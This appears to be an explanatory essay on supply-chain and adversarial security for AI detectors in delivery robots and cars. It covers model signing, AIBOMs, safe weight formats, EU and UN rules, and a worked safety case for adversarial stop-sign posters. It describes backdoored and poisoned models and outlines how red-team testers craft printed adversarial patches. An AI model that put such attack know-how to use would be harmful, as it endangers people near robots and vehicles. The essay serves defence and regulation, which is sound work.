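
SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit string. Changing one weight gives a completely different string, and finding another file with the same string would take about 2^256 attempts. If the hash of the downloaded detector matches the published one, the company has the file that the publisher hashed. But an intruder who can replace the file on a website may also be able to replace the hash beside it.

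A digital signature deals with that problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved this exact file, but not whether that person was honest or had stolen the key.

A model usually comes as several files, including weights, settings and sometimes code. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, therefore hashes every file and signs the list of hashes. If an attacker altered only the settings file, the signature check would fail. The tool can use ordinary keys or Sigstore, a service that issues a certificate that lasts for minutes and links the signature to an identity, such as an email address. Sigstore also records the signature in a public log and leaves no long-lived key to steal, although someone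 who took over the publisher's account could still sign.

An AI bill of materials, or AIBOM, lists details about a model, including its datasets, the model it started from and its known limitations. If researchers later discover that someone poisoned a public dataset, a robot company can search its AIBOMs for every model trained on it. However, the supplier writes the list and can leave things out.

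| What happened | Hash | Signature | AIBOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file changed during download | Detects it | Detects it | No help |
| An intruder replaced the file and its published hash | Misses it | Detects it, unless the intruder can also sign | No help |
| A dataset used in training turns out to be poisoned | No help | No help | Identifies the model, if the list is complete |
| The supplier planted a backdoor before signing | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

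In the last case, every record could be accurate. The hash would match, the signature would be valid, and the AIBOM might list the poisoned dataset. NCSC-NZ says that fuller tracking of every change to a dataset since its creation is still in development.

The supplier's signature also stops being useful once the company changes the model. Fine-tuning, compression and compilation each produce a new file with a new hash. To keep the model traceable, the company has to sign each new file and record its source file, the tool that made it and the settings used. The guidance recommends a registry of model versions the company has verified, tested and approved. An engineer could then trace the binary on a robot back to the original download.

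The guidance also suggests reproducible builds, in which the supplier releases the components and instructions so the buyer can build the model and compare checksums. This works well for much ordinary software but is harder for a trained network, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order on each run, and two runs without tampering can end with slightly different weights. If the training data contained a backdoor, the rebuilt model would have it too, so comparing checksums would not reveal it.

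### File formats that hold only numbers

The guidance recommends "non-executable and weight-only formats" and finds that they rarely have significant downsides. The best-known example is safetensors, which Hugging Face developed. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists the name, size and position of each table of weights. The rest is raw numbers, which the loading software copies into memory. Unlike a pickle file, it contains no instructions for the software to run.

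If a supplier offers only a pickle file, the company can load it with a setting that permits only weights and a few harmless types of object. This protection is weaker because the loader still has to interpret the file's instructions and refuse the dangerous ones. In April 2025, the developers of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, disclosed a flaw that let a malicious file run code despite this setting. They had fixed it in version 2.6.

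Neither precaution affects what the model has learned. A detector with a backdoor works just as well in safetensors as in any other format.

### What the law requires

Laws on cars and AI systems are binding, unlike this advice, but they are no more specific about robustness. The table includes two voluntary standards for comparison.

| Rule or standard | Position in December 2026 | Main demand | Required level of robustness |
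|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Applies to the first high-risk systems from December 2027 | Resilience to errors and attacks | "Appropriate", with no figure |
| UN Regulation 155 | In force, and covers all new cars in the EU | A security process, risk assessment and tests | None |
| US connected-vehicle rule | Software limits start with model year 2027 | No restricted suppliers without authorisation | None |
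| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, with evidence | Set by the developer |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | A safety case with independent assessment | Set by the developer |

Article 15 is the only one of the three laws that names the attacks in this field. It requires high-risk systems to include, "where appropriate", measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples (European Commission, *Article 15*). Providers must state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the article doesn't require them to state its accuracy under attack. A camera's instructions could therefore report 95 per cent accuracy on clean images without giving its accuracy on images containing adversarial patches.

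Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that the AI Act treats accidental failures, such as a detector blinded by low sun, as a matter of robustness, and attacks, such as a sticker that fools the detector, as a matter of cybersecurity. The EU's older Cybersecurity Act covers both accidents and attacks, yet a certificate under that law can count as proof of cybersecurity under the AI Act. Nolte and colleagues expect this to cause confusion. They also note that the AI Act regulates whole systems, while most research tests models. Regulating the whole system seems sensible for a robot, given how poorly the success rates in research papers predicted what happened on production cars. But it means that a developer can't show compliance with a good robustness benchmark score alone.

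### Who has to comply, and when

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Article 15 applies from 2 December 2027 to a list of high-risk uses, including identifying people remotely by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

However, Article 15 doesn't directly bind the manufacturers of many products that move. The AI Act puts cars and aircraft, including drones, in a group of products that have their own safety laws. The Commission must consider the AI Act's requirements when it writes rules under those laws. The July regulation moved machinery, which probably includes delivery robots, into the same group. A security camera that identifies faces may therefore have to comply with Article 15 before any delivery robot, car or drone has to meet an equivalent rule.

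The Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. The regulation itself takes effect on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks. The regulation already covers software, autonomous systems and cybersecurity in general terms. EUROGIP gives a vision system that detects people as an example of AI that affects a machine's safety, and cautions that the change's real effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

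Whether these requirements will cover the stop-sign detector depends partly on whether it is a "safety component". The July regulation narrowed one part of that definition to components that the provider says are intended to prevent or reduce risk. But the definition also covers any component whose failure endangers people, so if the robot relies on the detector to cross roads, describing it as a navigation aid shouldn't be enough to exempt it.

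Products already on sale get more time. If a manufacturer lawfully sells one unit of a face-identifying camera before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. It isn't obvious whether retraining the camera's detector would count as a significant change, although new weights can completely change its resistance to attack.

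### The missing standards

Technical standards are supposed to turn "appropriate" into something a company can test. If a provider follows a standard that the EU has formally adopted, authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025, since updated), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service.

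The standard on attacks is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), circulated for comment in May, has clauses on testing for poisoning, adversarial testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, red-team testing and acceptance criteria. These clauses are much closer to the tests researchers run than anything in the law. The draft promises "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure is adequate. But if a technique isn't reasonably attainable, a provider may use something else and justify the choice in its documentation.

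The draft also defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a normal one. This describes invisible pixel changes better than it describes a two-by-four-metre road poster, and a company could use it to justify testing only the attacks that matter least on a street. The law is broader and covers any input designed to make the model err. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a separate draft on how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems.

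### Rules for cars

UN Regulation 155 covers cars, vans, lorries and buses in the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. A manufacturer must first show that it has a system for managing cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers. It must then assess the risks to each type of vehicle, add protections and test them before an authority approves that type for sale. In the EU, these rules have applied to all new vehicles since July 2024.

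The regulation is enforceable because an authority can refuse approval. But its list of threats concentrates on servers, communications, software updates and the vehicle's data. It sets no maximum attack success rate for sign detectors, and a manufacturer could satisfy much of it without testing any printed adversarial patches. Its vehicle categories don't include pavement robots.

The United States restricts suppliers instead. A Commerce Department rule from January 2025 limits certain Chinese-linked vehicle software from the 2027 model year and hardware from 2030, according to *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that draws on Reuters. Ford had to ask for authorisation to keep importing the China-built Lincoln Nautilus. The company says it develops the car's software in the United States and installs it in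 China. On 1 December, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still listed Ford among the companies seeking authorisation. A proposed law would also limit who may own a carmaker, according to *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026).

Restricting suppliers could reduce the risk that a hostile government orders a company to plant a backdoor. It doesn't prevent sticker attacks or require anyone to examine a model from an approved supplier. The Nautilus case shows that the rule doesn't test the software's behaviour, because the same software would need no authorisation on these grounds if Ford installed it elsewhere.

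### Voluntary standards and safety cases

Two voluntary standards come closer to requiring evidence about the machine itself. UL 4600 covers self-driving cars and other autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues note that both emphasise the link between a model's errors and failures of the whole vehicle, and the need to know which kinds of input matter for safety. Neither sets a pass mark for adversarial patches, so the developer sets its own targets and has to defend them.

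Under UL 4600, that defence must be a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that the robot can safely deliver parcels in one town, and breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues cite the researcher Burton, who concluded that machine learning needs more than one form of evidence and that the argument must also explain how a model's weaknesses could cause the whole system to fail.

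For the delivery robot, writing the claim means deciding which mistake is dangerous. If the robot misses a real stop sign, it will probably assume that drivers won't stop, and wait. If it detects a stop sign that isn't there, it may cross in front of a driver who has no reason to slow down. One branch of the safety case could therefore be about false signs:

**Claim.** When someone has put up a poster that imitates a stop sign, the robot starts to cross in front of a moving vehicle in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts.

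**Threat model.** The attacker wants to cause a collision and can put one printed poster, up to a metre square, anywhere beside the road. The attacker may have the public model that the company started from, but not the finished model's weights. The company still gives its testers those weights so that they can look for stronger attacks than this attacker could easily make.

The developer must test the compiled model that will run on the robot. Testers optimise 20 adversarial posters on the full-precision model, where they can compute gradients. They print the posters, photograph them at many distances and in different light, and run the photos through the compiled binary on the robot's own processor. This shows which posters still fool the deployed model. It doesn't show how often a poster would make the robot cross, because a model that fails on one frame tends to fail on neighbouring frames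 too.

**Test of the whole machine.** On a closed course, the robot approaches a junction with a poster in place while a soft dummy car drives towards it. If there are no failures in n independent runs, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Thirty clean runs cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 9.5 per cent. The company needs 299 clean runs to support its claim of less than 1 per cent. If it divided those runs among all 20 posters, each would get about 15, and any one of them could still work up to 18 per cent of the time. An attacker needs only one good poster, so the company should use all 299 runs to test the strongest one from the earlier test. If the robot fails once, the company needs 473 runs in total, with no further failures, to support the same claim.

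The test might also lead to a better design. The planner could let the robot cross only once an approaching car has slowed down, regardless of the signs. The argument would then depend much less on the detector, but more on how well the robot measures the speed of cars.

The result applies only to the poster, weather and junctions tested. A better search might find a stronger poster, and the attacker might use a larger one. A backdoor with an unknown trigger needs its own branch of the safety argument, where the evidence will be weaker because scanners miss unfamiliar triggers. The company should list the changes that would make the result out of date, such as new weights, a new compiler version or a different camera.

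An outsider can dispute every part of this. A reviewer might say that the poster should be larger than a metre, or that 1 in 100 is too many, and the company would have to answer. A statement that the detector has "appropriate" robustness would be much harder to dispute.

### When paperwork replaces evidence

*Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, turns legal duties under the AI Act into a checklist of yes-or-no items. One item is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness test reports covering difficult or imperfect conditions. The robot company could truthfully answer yes even if it had tested only one old sticker design in good light, or if the report showed that the detector had failed.

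Checklists are still useful because they take little effort, catch steps that a busy team has forgotten, and reveal important gaps, such as a supplier that can't say where its training data came from. They become a problem when people treat a completed list as proof that the machine is safe. An item such as "robustness tested" would be more informative if it also required the threat model, the file version, the number of trials and the result.

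A safety case can go wrong in the same way. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe, so the work became largely a paperwork exercise and missed serious dangers. A team that has spent two years on a delivery robot would be under similar pressure to find it safe.

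Outside testers can reduce that pressure. The TrojAI final report calls for a red team, a group that attacks a system on its owner's behalf, or a certification body. Such a body could work like TrojAI's own competition, in which NIST kept its test models secret and ran the scanners itself. A robot company would hand over the final file and a finished machine without knowing which posters or triggers the testers would use.

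The testers would need access to the weights, which some suppliers may refuse to give, and enough money to keep up with new attacks. If they scanned large numbers of models for backdoors, they would also have to deal with false alarms. Europe already has part of the necessary structure. The July regulation creates codes for the kinds of AI that an assessment body is competent to judge, including one for systems that process images and video. A code shows that a body is qualified to examine a detector, but it doesn't specify how many printed patches the body should try.
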